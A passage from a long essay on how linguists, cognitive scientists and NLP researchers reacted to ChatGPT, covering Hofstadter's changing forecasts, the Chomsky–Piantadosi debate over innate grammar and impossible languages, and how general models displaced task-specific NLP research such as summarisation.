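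Hofstadter's change of mind was real but smaller than a full reversal. In 2014 he described himself as "very skeptical" of predictions that machines would soon overtake people, though he feared they might be right. By 2023 he thought it might be five years away.

### GPT-4 writing as Hofstadter

A little over a week after Kim released the interview, Hofstadter attacked GPT-4 in *The Atlantic*. A reader had sent him a GPT-4 essay, written in the first person as Hofstadter, about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the essay "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), and was baffled that intelligent friends let such systems do their thinking for them. He feared that if people came to treat chatbots as authorities, they would lose the ability to tell truth from fakery. *Hofstadter on LLMs*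 (2023) quotes him calling the models "repellent and threatening to humanity".

Much of this is compatible with the interview. Fluent systems can be dangerous while they make mistakes and still be dangerous once they stop making them. But in *The Atlantic* he also described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", when he had just told Kim that people were mistaken to think such output inherently meaningless. The GPT-4 essay may simply have annoyed him, because it was about a subject he knew better than anyone else.

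His opinion of machine translation had moved further. He had once complained that translation programs were shallow, but in *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, an essay in The Atlantic from the same month, he worried that they were good enough to make people give up learning languages. He also called a runaway "intelligence explosion" the scariest aspect of AI. He wrote about language learning again three years later, in June 2026, in *Why Learning a Language Still Matters* for TIME (Hofstadter, 2026).

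### What he has said since

In June 2025, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him. Hofstadter said that it did, as did all of today's AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and pushes harder on the accelerator. He thought an explosion of machine intelligence was "very possible". He also stood by *I Am a Strange Loop*, which he believes contains the essence of an explanation of consciousness.

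A few weeks later the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus published, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, a letter that Hofstadter had written to someone who believed a chatbot had become conscious (Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* gives the date as 9 July 2025). Hofstadter had received dozens of similar messages, many treating "recursion" as a holy grail. He wrote that he found nothing in the chatbot's text that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He put its appeal down to the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute a mind to a program that talks, named after a 1960s chatbot. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death.

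The letter is hard to reconcile with the slippery slope Hofstadter described in 2023. His criticism of the writing is compatible with that earlier view, because he was judging particular passages full of borrowed science fiction, and a system that thinks can still write empty prose. But the requirement of physical experience was not part of what he told Kim, and it would rule out a text-only model however well it reasoned.

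Hofstadter has therefore mostly returned to his 2022 opinion about whether machines can have selves, but he has kept his newer forecast of how soon they will surpass people. That is reasonable, because a machine need not be conscious to outthink people. His remark to Kim that the human mind might not be so mysterious seems to reflect his despair that summer more than a settled view. He had new evidence for the change in his forecast, since the systems could now do things he had expected to take centuries.

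Hofstadter's forecast also changed less suddenly than the interview made it seem. He told Horgan that in about 1993 he wrote an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to make it 2033.

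## Linguists and cognitive scientists divided over language models

Hofstadter was shaken because a system he considered too simple for thought had begun to write well. Some linguists and cognitive scientists thought they could find out a good deal about how people learn and understand language from a program that learns fluent language from text alone, while others thought they could find out nothing. The dispute was fierce because, according to one of the most influential theories in linguistics, nobody could learn a language from text alone.

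### The argument for innate grammar

Noam Chomsky, who has shaped linguistics since the 1950s, argues that children hear too little language to work out its grammar unless they are born knowing part of it. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first produces "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", which no speaker accepts.

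A child can't learn this from a short sentence such as "The accordion is wet". It has only one "is", so it fits both a rule that moves the first "is" and a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. Children hear mostly short sentences, yet they settle on the rule about the main clause. Chomsky concluded that children never consider rules that depend on counting words, because an innate "universal grammar" makes them look for rules about phrases nested inside one another. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus, and they call the tradition built on it generative linguistics.

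Language models learn from far more language than children do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz write in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, and that three-year-olds already produce largely grammatical sentences. They put GPT-3's training text at 300 billion tokens, about 10,000 times what a three-year-old has heard.

If universal grammar exists, there should be languages that people cannot learn in the normal way. One example would be a language that makes a sentence negative by putting a word a fixed number of words from the start. Linguists call these "impossible languages", and they became the main test in the argument over ChatGPT.

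### Chomsky's essay and Piantadosi's paper

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the *New York Times* six days before GPT-4's release, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If that is true, a program's success with English cannot explain why human languages have the forms they do. Chomsky had made the same point to Gary Marcus by imagining a physicist whose theory of everything is "Anything goes", which is compatible with every fact and so explains none.

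Some of the essay's other evidence was poor. The three authors thought a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, but existing models read it correctly. They also took ChatGPT's refusal to give an opinion on the ethics of making Mars habitable as a sign of "moral indifference born of unintelligence". But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give answers that people rated highly, and the raters may have preferred evasive answers to moral questions.

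Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, took the opposite side in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which he posted in 2023 and published in 2024. Generative linguists had argued, sometimes with what they presented as proofs, that nobody could learn grammar from examples without strong innate constraints. Language models have none of the constraints the linguists proposed, yet they write grammatical English. When Piantadosi gave ChatGPT the accordion sentence, it moved the correct "is".

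He also argued that a trained model is itself a scientific theory. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with its square. The physicist can write one equation that covers both possibilities,

F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²,

and find the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 0 supports the inverse-square law, so adjusting a parameter amounts to choosing between theories. Training a language model similarly chooses among an enormous number of possible grammars, though it is very hard to read the chosen grammar from billions of parameters. On SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests, a variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%, and Piantadosi complained that generative linguists had not entered a system of their own.

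### The replies

Kodner and colleagues replied to Piantadosi that language models do not explain human language, just as aeroplanes do not explain how birds fly. They also argued that people must be able to interpret a theory, and that judging whether a model matches human ability requires a separate theory of that ability. In a one-page reply, Rawski and Baumont accused Piantadosi of a logical error, because a model can behave like people without working the way they do. Piantadosi agreed that his argument was not deductive, but said that most science is not either.

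Piantadosi is right about science in general, but the fluency of language models is weak evidence that people learn language the same way, because quite different mechanisms could also produce fluent text. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that grammar cannot be learned without strong innate constraints, since one successful learner refutes that claim. However, Chomsky's argument was always about learning from as little language as a child hears, and GPT-4 learned from far more.

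Piantadosi replied that models probably need most of their training text to learn about the world and very little of it to learn grammar. He cited research in which models learned most features of syntax after training on 10 million to 100 million words. Kodner and colleagues objected that 100 million words is about what a ten-year-old has heard, whereas children master much of English grammar by three or four. They also suspected that models pass the usual grammar tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Even so, if Piantadosi's figures are right, models need perhaps a few times as much language as a child to learn grammar, rather than 10,000 times as much.

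Kodner and colleagues also cited a mathematical result that no learner can master every possible language from a realistic amount of data. Any model that learns from little data must therefore have built-in preferences, and they asked what those could be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". Piantadosi agreed that some preferences were necessary but thought they could be general ones that are useful for many tasks. The remaining disagreement is about whether people's innate preferences are specific to language.

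A few generative linguists conceded some points. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) called Piantadosi's attack "ruthless" but said generative linguists deserved it, and partly accepted his criticism of the poverty of the stimulus argument.

### Testing impossible languages

The only experiment behind Chomsky's claim about impossible languages was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had used an older kind of neural network. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much larger test. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English text and on versions of the same text that they had altered in one of four ways:

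- They shuffled every sentence at random.
- They shuffled sentences by a fixed rule, either giving all sentences of the same length the same new order or rearranging tokens only within groups of three, five or ten.
- They reversed all or part of every sentence.
- They moved a marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural, so that it came four words or four tokens after the verb instead of directly after it.

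They trained five models on each language and measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that depended on sentence length and then shuffles within small groups. The models learned the reversed languages nearly as well as English, and the differences for the counting rules were "quite minimal". Among the counting-rule experiments, models predicted the marker best when it directly followed the verb. But the models that had to count learned to do so, and they tracked whether the subject was singular or plural in much the same way as the others.

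Some of these gaps are more informative than others. A sentence of ten different words has about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling it at random can add as much as 22 bits of unpredictability, which would make prediction harder for any learner. A fixed rearrangement adds none, because each rearranged sentence is as probable as the original. A perfect learner would eventually do equally well on the original and rearranged sentences, so GPT-2's difficulty with fixed shuffles shows a preference. Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 prefers patterns among nearby words, which human languages also tend to have. But the preference was slight for languages with counting rules, which best test Chomsky's theory.

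Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argued that one easily learned impossible language is enough to show that a model does not learn as people do. Difficulty with others proves little, because every learning method must do badly on something. They also noted that models need far more data than children. Piantadosi had mocked linguists for complaining both that models learn too slowly and that they learn too much, but the complaints are compatible, because a learner with weak preferences would need a lot of data and would also accept strange languages.

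Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that every altered language in the 2024 experiment, which they had helped to run, was harder than English. That is true, although the margin was small in several cases. They also argued that people may not pass Bowers and Mitchell's test. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition emphasise that the volunteers' brains handled the real and impossible rules differently. The study also could not show what a child would do, and raising a child on an impossible language to find out would be unethical.

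Later experiments with other languages gave mixed results:

| Study | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?* | 12 | Nearly every real language was easier than its own altered versions, but some real languages were harder than altered versions of others |
| Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* | 9 | The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what a coin toss would give |

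The two teams altered the languages differently. Yang and colleagues mostly used shuffles, which badly disrupt a sentence. One of Ziv and colleagues' changes only swapped the first and third words. That should make little difference to a model's average score, so chance could easily decide which version scored better. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model on each version, since they used 81 hours of computing, at about an hour per model, for 81 sets of text. When they swapped each pair of neighbouring words throughout the sentence, the real language was easier in eight of the nine cases.

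*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much bigger gap, with a final loss of 0.83 for natural language and 1.81 for a reversed version, but these figures also come from a single training run each.

Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is therefore wrong about heavily scrambled languages and close to right about some subtler ones, including those with counting rules. But these later results all come from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and his claim was about ChatGPT.

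### Form and function

Part of the disagreement arose because people used "language" to mean both grammar and the thinking that people do with it. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguished formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people.

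Mahowald and colleagues based their distinction between form and function on neuroscience. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes in its review of the debate that some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still solve logic puzzles and compose music. Early language models, by contrast, wrote good sentences but often reasoned badly. Mahowald and colleagues found them surprisingly good at form and "spotty" at function. Piantadosi accepted this and used it against Chomsky, who thinks of language mainly as an instrument of thought. Piantadosi argued that if a system can acquire grammar without robust reasoning, the two may be separate in people as well.

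This middle position has held up well. Mahowald and colleagues said that functional competence often required specialized further training or connections to outside programs. Companies later used both, for example in reasoning models such as o1 and in systems that run code. Mahowald and colleagues did not predict how good the results would be, so their position did not imply that models would always reason badly.

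Researchers have since looked for the same division inside the models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found little overlap between the parts of a network that handle formal tasks and those that handle functional ones. But it also found little overlap among the parts that handle different formal tasks, so it did not identify a single language system like the one in the human brain.

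### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never been on land taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

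The octopus can do this undetected during small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. Since those intentions are usually about things outside language, they conclude that no amount of text can teach meaning. Bender later co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, which made a related criticism of large language models.

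The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had read only two people's messages, whereas ChatGPT was trained on a huge number of descriptions of bears, sticks and fights, and it can give sensible advice about a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the people who wrote those descriptions knew what they meant, and that the reader supplies the meaning of the advice. But then the argument no longer implies that a model will fail at any particular task, and the dispute is mostly about how to use the word "meaning".

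Piantadosi rejects their definition. He thinks much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those relations. He cites evidence that, in simple domains, researchers can match a language model's internal map of concepts to the real world with only a few labelled examples. This supports a weaker conclusion than that of Hofstadter, who went on from meaning to "some degree of consciousness". The original argument also applies less and less to the systems companies build, because many of these systems now learn from images as well as text.

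### Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell

Marcus had argued for more than 20 years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. He published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and ChatGPT did not change his view. Piantadosi thought Marcus's comparison of language models to a phone's autocomplete was "far too shallow", because a system that only repeated what it had seen could not write a coherent new story about an ant sinking an aircraft carrier.

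Marcus nevertheless became more alarmed in 2023. He signed the pause letter, and in May he testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman and called for independent safety reviews. He argued in his newsletter that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because companies were giving unreliable systems to millions of people, some of whom would use them to spread lies. ChatGPT's popularity supported his concern about how quickly people were adopting the technology.

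In August 2025 Marcus called OpenAI's GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He also credited much of the recent progress to tools that run code, which he regards as the symbolic methods he had recommended. He is partly right, but reasoning models also improved a great deal without those tools. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 fits his account less well, because a language model did much of the work of finding it and a symbolic program only checked the result.

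Mitchell paid more attention to how people test the models. She warned that a model can pass a human exam because it has seen similar questions or found a shortcut. In a March 2023 paper, she and David Krakauer described a field almost evenly split over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language. They suggested that models might have a kind of understanding unlike people's.

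Her own test used puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver works out a rule from a few examples, such as "keep only the shape inside the box", and applies it to a new grid. In November 2023 she and her colleagues reported that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%. In October 2025 they reported that the best models matched or beat people on text versions of the puzzles. But when asked to state the rule they had used, the models were more likely than people to describe a superficial pattern that happened to give the correct answer.

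Mitchell had therefore changed her mind about what models could do, but she still doubted that they did it the way people do. A superficial rule matters if it fails on new cases, so the natural next step is to test models on puzzles where the rule gives the wrong answer. If they solved those too, it would be much harder to argue that they had missed the idea.

### Who changed their minds, and who was afraid

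| Person or group | What changed after ChatGPT | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull | Nothing | Damage to science and ethics |
| Piantadosi | He grew more confident in learning from data | Energy use, mentioned in a footnote |
| Chesi | He accepted part of the case against his own tradition | The future of generative linguistics |
| Marcus | His theory stayed the same, but he saw more urgency | Unreliable systems in wide use |
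| Mitchell | Her estimate of what models can do rose | Poor tests and exaggerated claims |

Of these people, only Hofstadter announced a large change in when he expected human-level AI. Chomsky and his co-authors said it "may come" but could not come from programs like ChatGPT. Most of the others were arguing about how people learn or understand language. Evidence about a machine bears on that only indirectly, which helps explain why so few of them revised a theory.

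These researchers' opinions of the models' language did not determine how afraid they were. Piantadosi was more impressed than almost anyone and called the models "a gift". Marcus was much less impressed and signed the pause letter. Mitchell accepted that the models were fluent and argued at the Munk Debate that AI was not an existential threat, while Hofstadter was terrified. Fluency alone is weak evidence of whether a system will pursue harmful goals or whether people can control it, and a system that understands nothing can still do harm if enough people rely on it.

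Futrell and Mahowald explicitly separated the two questions. They believe language models have mastered ordinary language use and will transform the study of it. They named their original article after *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film about nuclear war, and wrote that avoiding catastrophe with AI would take a great deal of effort, as it had with atomic weapons.

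## Natural language processing researchers whose subfields became obsolete

ChatGPT created a practical problem for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that builds programs to handle human language. It could do many of the things they were building programs to do. Few linguists, by contrast, had to give up a theory because of it.

### One task, one dataset, one system

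Before 2022, NLP researchers divided their field into tasks. Some were useful in themselves, like translation, summarisation and answering questions about a passage. Others were meant as steps towards understanding language, like parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). Each task had its own specialists, who published datasets of inputs paired with correct answers. A research group trained a system on part of a dataset, tested it on the rest, and could publish a paper if it beat the previous best score.

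Older researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) recalled that people once judged programs by demonstration and got research money with few conditions. The Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences released in 1993, gave researchers a common test. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later made yearly scores a condition of funding. One interviewee recalled that researchers spent about 20 years raising scores on a single task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on.

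In October 2018 Google released BERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Researchers could now fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on examples of one task, instead of training a new network from scratch. By 2021 nearly 47% of the papers in the field's main archive cited it. But each task still needed its own examples and its own fine-tuned model.

### What researchers believed in mid-2022

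*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reported a survey that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran that May and June. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, then guessed what share of the field would agree. Of the 480 people who finished, Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of all such people. Researchers in the United States were overrepresented, and many respondents had found the survey on Twitter.

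One statement in the survey was that scaling up existing techniques with the data and computing power that might exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would, the largest error in the survey.

Caution may explain part of the error. Respondents guessed by choosing a band, and someone with no idea would probably choose 40–60%, which raises the average guess for an unpopular opinion. But caution can't explain the errors about linguistics. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as parse trees, would be necessary for some important problems, so choosing the middle band would have been nearly right. Yet the average guesses for this statement and two similar ones were 12 to 19 points too low. Researchers seem to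 have assumed that the loudest opinions were the most common.

ChatGPT showed that general techniques had gone further than most of the 83% in the survey expected, but it did not prove them wrong, because it left many important problems unsolved. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, later told Quanta Magazine that when he read the survey at his first conference, he thought the people who believed in scaling sounded like "nutcases".

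### The conference a week after ChatGPT

Dugan was one of 19 current and former NLP researchers in an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in 2025. The journalist who compiled it wrote in a newsletter post, Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), that the aim was to record how the change felt, not what the experiments found. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how people reacted, though the researchers were recalling reactions from two years or more earlier.

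GPT-3 shocked some of these researchers in 2020. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he calls what followed a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick, but had to admit that it was not.

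EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, took place a week after ChatGPT's release. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembers people asking over lunch what was left to work on, and someone asking whether this would be the last NLP conference. Nazneen Rajani gave a keynote there, and a few days later her manager at Hugging Face told her that the company had fired part of its research team and that everyone who stayed would either build large models or train them to follow instructions. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Dugan says nobody he knew quit, but some slowed down or became cynical.

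Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that researchers are used to losing a project because someone else publishes first, but that ChatGPT had eliminated "entire types of research". The main loss was designing a system for one standard task and fine-tuning it on that task's dataset. Classifying short texts also lost its importance. Potts used to work a great deal on classifying sentences as expressing positive or negative emotion, and he now considers such questions peripheral. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed thought classification had been solved as early as 2020.

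Other work still seemed worthwhile but was no longer practical in a university, because it required building a model as large as OpenAI's. Beltagy compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, without which physicists could not do certain experiments. When EMNLP met again in December 2023, Dugan saw little except studies of how to prompt and evaluate language models.

### How a prompt replaced summarisation systems

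News summarisation shows how a whole line of research could lose its purpose. Researchers needed summaries of hundreds of thousands of articles. Writing that many would have been too expensive, so they collected existing text that resembled summaries. One standard dataset used the bullet points that CNN and the *Daily Mail* printed beside their articles. Another, XSum, used the first sentence of each BBC article as its summary and removed that sentence from the article.

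Researchers usually scored a system with ROUGE, which compares its summary with the one in the dataset. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

2L / (m + n).

Suppose the dataset's summary is "Court rejects appeal over school closure". "Judges refuse to reconsider plan to shut school" means much the same but scores 14% (2 / 14) because the two share only the word "school". "Court rejects appeal over hospital closure" is false but scores 83% (10 / 12).

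*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems two months before ChatGPT came out. BRIO was the best specialised system, with a version fine-tuned on each dataset. T0 was a general model whose training had included the standard summarisation datasets. The third, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, received only the article and a request to summarise it in a given number of sentences.

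Goyal and colleagues collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles published in 2022, so that the systems were unlikely to have seen them. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst. BRIO often failed obviously on the BBC articles, and the researchers replaced those summaries by hand with better attempts where they could. They also computed ROUGE scores on older articles from the standard datasets.

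| System | Judged best, CNN | Judged best, BBC | ROUGE-L, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 31.4 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 28.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | 58% | 57% | 24.7 | 20.6 |

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3, which had the lowest ROUGE scores. A specialist who raised BRIO's score by another point would therefore have had no reason to expect readers to like its summaries better. Users could also ask GPT-3 for a shorter summary, or one about a particular person in the article, while a specialist would have needed new training data to provide either.

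The preference was not overwhelming on individual articles, since all three readers chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of them. Goyal and colleagues thought that a system fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might beat GPT-3. Much of the specialists' trouble came from their data. When people checked the XSum summaries against the articles for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), they judged only 37% to be faithful. Deleting the opening sentence to use it as the summary probably caused much of this, because that sentence could contain facts missing from the rest of the article. A system trained on such examples learns to invent facts.

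Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions mattered more than its size. An instruction-trained model with 350 million parameters wrote more coherent and relevant summaries than the original GPT-3, which was 500 times larger. Scaling was therefore not the only reason the specialists had fallen behind. When the researchers paid freelance writers for better summaries, readers rated the writers' summaries about equal to the best model's.

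In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (September 2023), Pu, Gao and Wan extended the comparison to GPT-4 and to five kinds of summary, including summaries of dialogue and computer code. For every kind, the people who judged the summaries preferred those by language models to those by specialised systems or by humans. Of 100 summarisation papers they sampled from the previous three years, about 70 mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets. They called such research "no longer meaningful". Their experiment was small, with 50 texts and two judges for each kind of summary, but Goyal and colleagues had already found the same preference in news summaries.

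Specialised systems kept one role, as cheaper imitations of general models. Building them can be useful, but it is a different job from advancing the field. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports that a small model learned to summarise better from summaries written by large language models than from the original human ones. Experts judged the best small model to be at least as good as GPT-3.5 in half of the cases.

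### Tasks on which ChatGPT scored lower

Summarisation suited a general model unusually well because the standard datasets were so bad. By contrast, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks, most of which ask for a label instead of free text, and it scored below the best specialised system on all of them.

| Task | ChatGPT | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam | 82.7 | 99.4 |
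| Answering questions about a passage | 69.2 | 90.8 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 88.1 | 92.1 |
| Naming the emotions in a comment | 25.6 | 52.8 |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 56.5 | 73.7 |

The largest gaps were on emotion tasks, and without those the average difference fell from 17 points to 10. People often disagree about which emotion a comment expresses, so the correct answer is whatever the dataset's labellers decided. A fine-tuned system learns their habits from thousands of examples, whereas ChatGPT had to guess them from the prompt. Spam is less a matter of opinion, but the specialised system was still much better at identifying it.

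*Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also found that ChatGPT often did worse than fine-tuned models. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, ChatGPT got 85.9% right and a fine-tuned PaLM got 95.8%. But PaLM was a large language model too, so this result shows the value of fine-tuning more than that of small specialised systems. ChatGPT had the highest score among models that received only a prompt.

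In early 2023, a company that needed an accurate spam filter still had good reason to train one. But a typical research paper took months of work to improve on the best previous score by a point or two, and ChatGPT came within 4 to 20 points of the best score on many tasks without any examples. Researchers feared that the next general model would close the gap and their work would be wasted. In the short run, that fear was only partly justified. When Kocoń and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five of the tasks, it did better than ChatGPT on three and worse on the two about emotion, and specialised systems still led on all five.

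### The comparison with 2005

Four NLP researchers pointed out in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) that something similar had happened before. One of them recalls attending a 2005 talk where Franz Och of Google showed a chart in which translation quality kept rising as Google trained its system on more text, up to more than a trillion words. Academics in the room feared for their grants, and students for their dissertations.

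Google's system used an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting how often word sequences appear in its training text. If "in the" appears 1,000 times and "in the rain" appears 20 times, the model gives "rain" a 2% chance of following "in the". Counting longer sequences improves the predictions, but longer sequences are rarer, so the model needs an enormous amount of text.

Translation quality rose by about the same amount each time the training text doubled, so each improvement required twice as much additional text as the one before. Google eventually looked for easier gains elsewhere. Computers became cheaper, and academics wrote a program, KenLM, that handled large n-gram models efficiently. In 2013 a university group with modest hardware clearly won the annual competition for translation into English. Neural networks then displaced the approach within a few years, and Google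 Translate switched to them in 2016. That change drew partly on the neural language model that Yoshua Bengio had published in 2003, which few translation researchers had taken up at the time.

Saphra and colleagues concluded that the new crisis would also pass, and they advised researchers to:

- develop efficient methods that will matter more as hardware improves;
- work on languages and subjects for which little text exists;
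- find better ways to measure quality, preferably by whether a system helps people do a concrete task;
- keep trying speculative ideas, as a few people had done with neural networks.

They added that history does not always repeat itself.

Universities have found it hardest to catch up in computing power. Saphra and colleagues themselves noted that the computation used by the largest models was doubling in less than a year, while hardware had historically doubled in power every two years. Even if the computation doubled only once a year, it would grow 256-fold over the eight years academics needed to catch up after Och's talk, while hardware would improve only 16-fold. A group would need a budget 16 times as large to keep pace. The Allen Institute for AI released a fully open language model, OLMo, in 2024, but Beltagy, who helped start the project, says the institute has more resources than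 most academic laboratories.

Their advice to work on neglected languages addressed a real gap. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that the first plan in India was to have a model work in English and translate its answers. But a translated maths problem about dividing a key lime pie makes little sense in Hindi, because most people in India do not know what that is. Bali became more interested in models that could adapt the question to the reader. Researchers could also still run small experiments. Julie Kallini, who began her doctorate in 2023 unsure what there would be to study, led the experiment on impossible languages, which used a small model from 2019.

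The advice about measuring quality has fared best. Saphra and colleagues had warned that people who give a text a single overall rating tend to reward fluency over accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested this by having readers rate separate qualities of summaries written by humans and by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude were more coherent. Readers also ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

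This result contradicts Pu and colleagues, who had counted far more unsupported statements in human summaries than in GPT-4's. Many of those statements were facts from outside the source. Liu and colleagues argue that human writers often add true background, which a checker who looks only at the source will count as an error. When they checked claims against outside knowledge, the human summaries did better. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a more important limit is that Liu and colleagues compared language models only with people, not with specialised systems. Their study therefore supports further research on summaries but gives little reason to return to building systems like BRIO.

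They also counted 278 papers on summarisation at the main NLP venues in 2025, up from 110 in 2020. The count shows that researchers did not abandon the subject, though its share of attention may have fallen because the whole field was growing quickly. Their work changed, and many of them now test general models instead of building rivals to them.

It is too early to judge the advice about speculative work. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, and some doubted that the field would reward such work, because reviewers favour whatever method is dominant. Most were pessimistic about the incentives to publish quickly and chase scores. Most also said that models could "solve" a dataset but rarely a problem. Nearly all the interviewees worked at Western institutions, and all had published at least three papers, so the sample leaves out new students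 and people who had given up.

### Why this change needed no view about extinction

These researchers changed their minds about the value of their own work. A specialist who saw a prompt do the job of a system that took months to build could conclude that it was time to choose another project, whatever they believed about when human-level AI would arrive or whether people could control it. Specialists had a strong motive to resist this conclusion, unlike people whose field becomes more important if their new opinion is true. A specialist's admission is therefore fairly strong evidence that the models had improved.

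Concern about catastrophe was already common in the field before ChatGPT. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, conducted months earlier, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder wording.

Researchers also responded to the upheaval in different ways. Julian Michael, who led the survey, told Quanta Magazine that he now works on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Sam Bowman, another of its organisers, began thinking about where scaling would lead while checking BERT-era benchmark results, and later joined Anthropic. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen was not upset, because she does not think language is "done". Emily Bender considers chatbots a dead end. McCoy is happy to work on AI because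 it is useful, but says studying odd corners of grammar would give him the most joy.

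## Researchers at AI companies who changed their views before ChatGPT

A group of OpenAI researchers left in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic, which Sam Bowman later joined. By then they had believed for some time that language models would keep improving as they got larger, so ChatGPT did not greatly surprise them. They reacted to much the same evidence as Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter, but two to five years earlier, when few people outside the companies were paying attention.

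### The scaling laws

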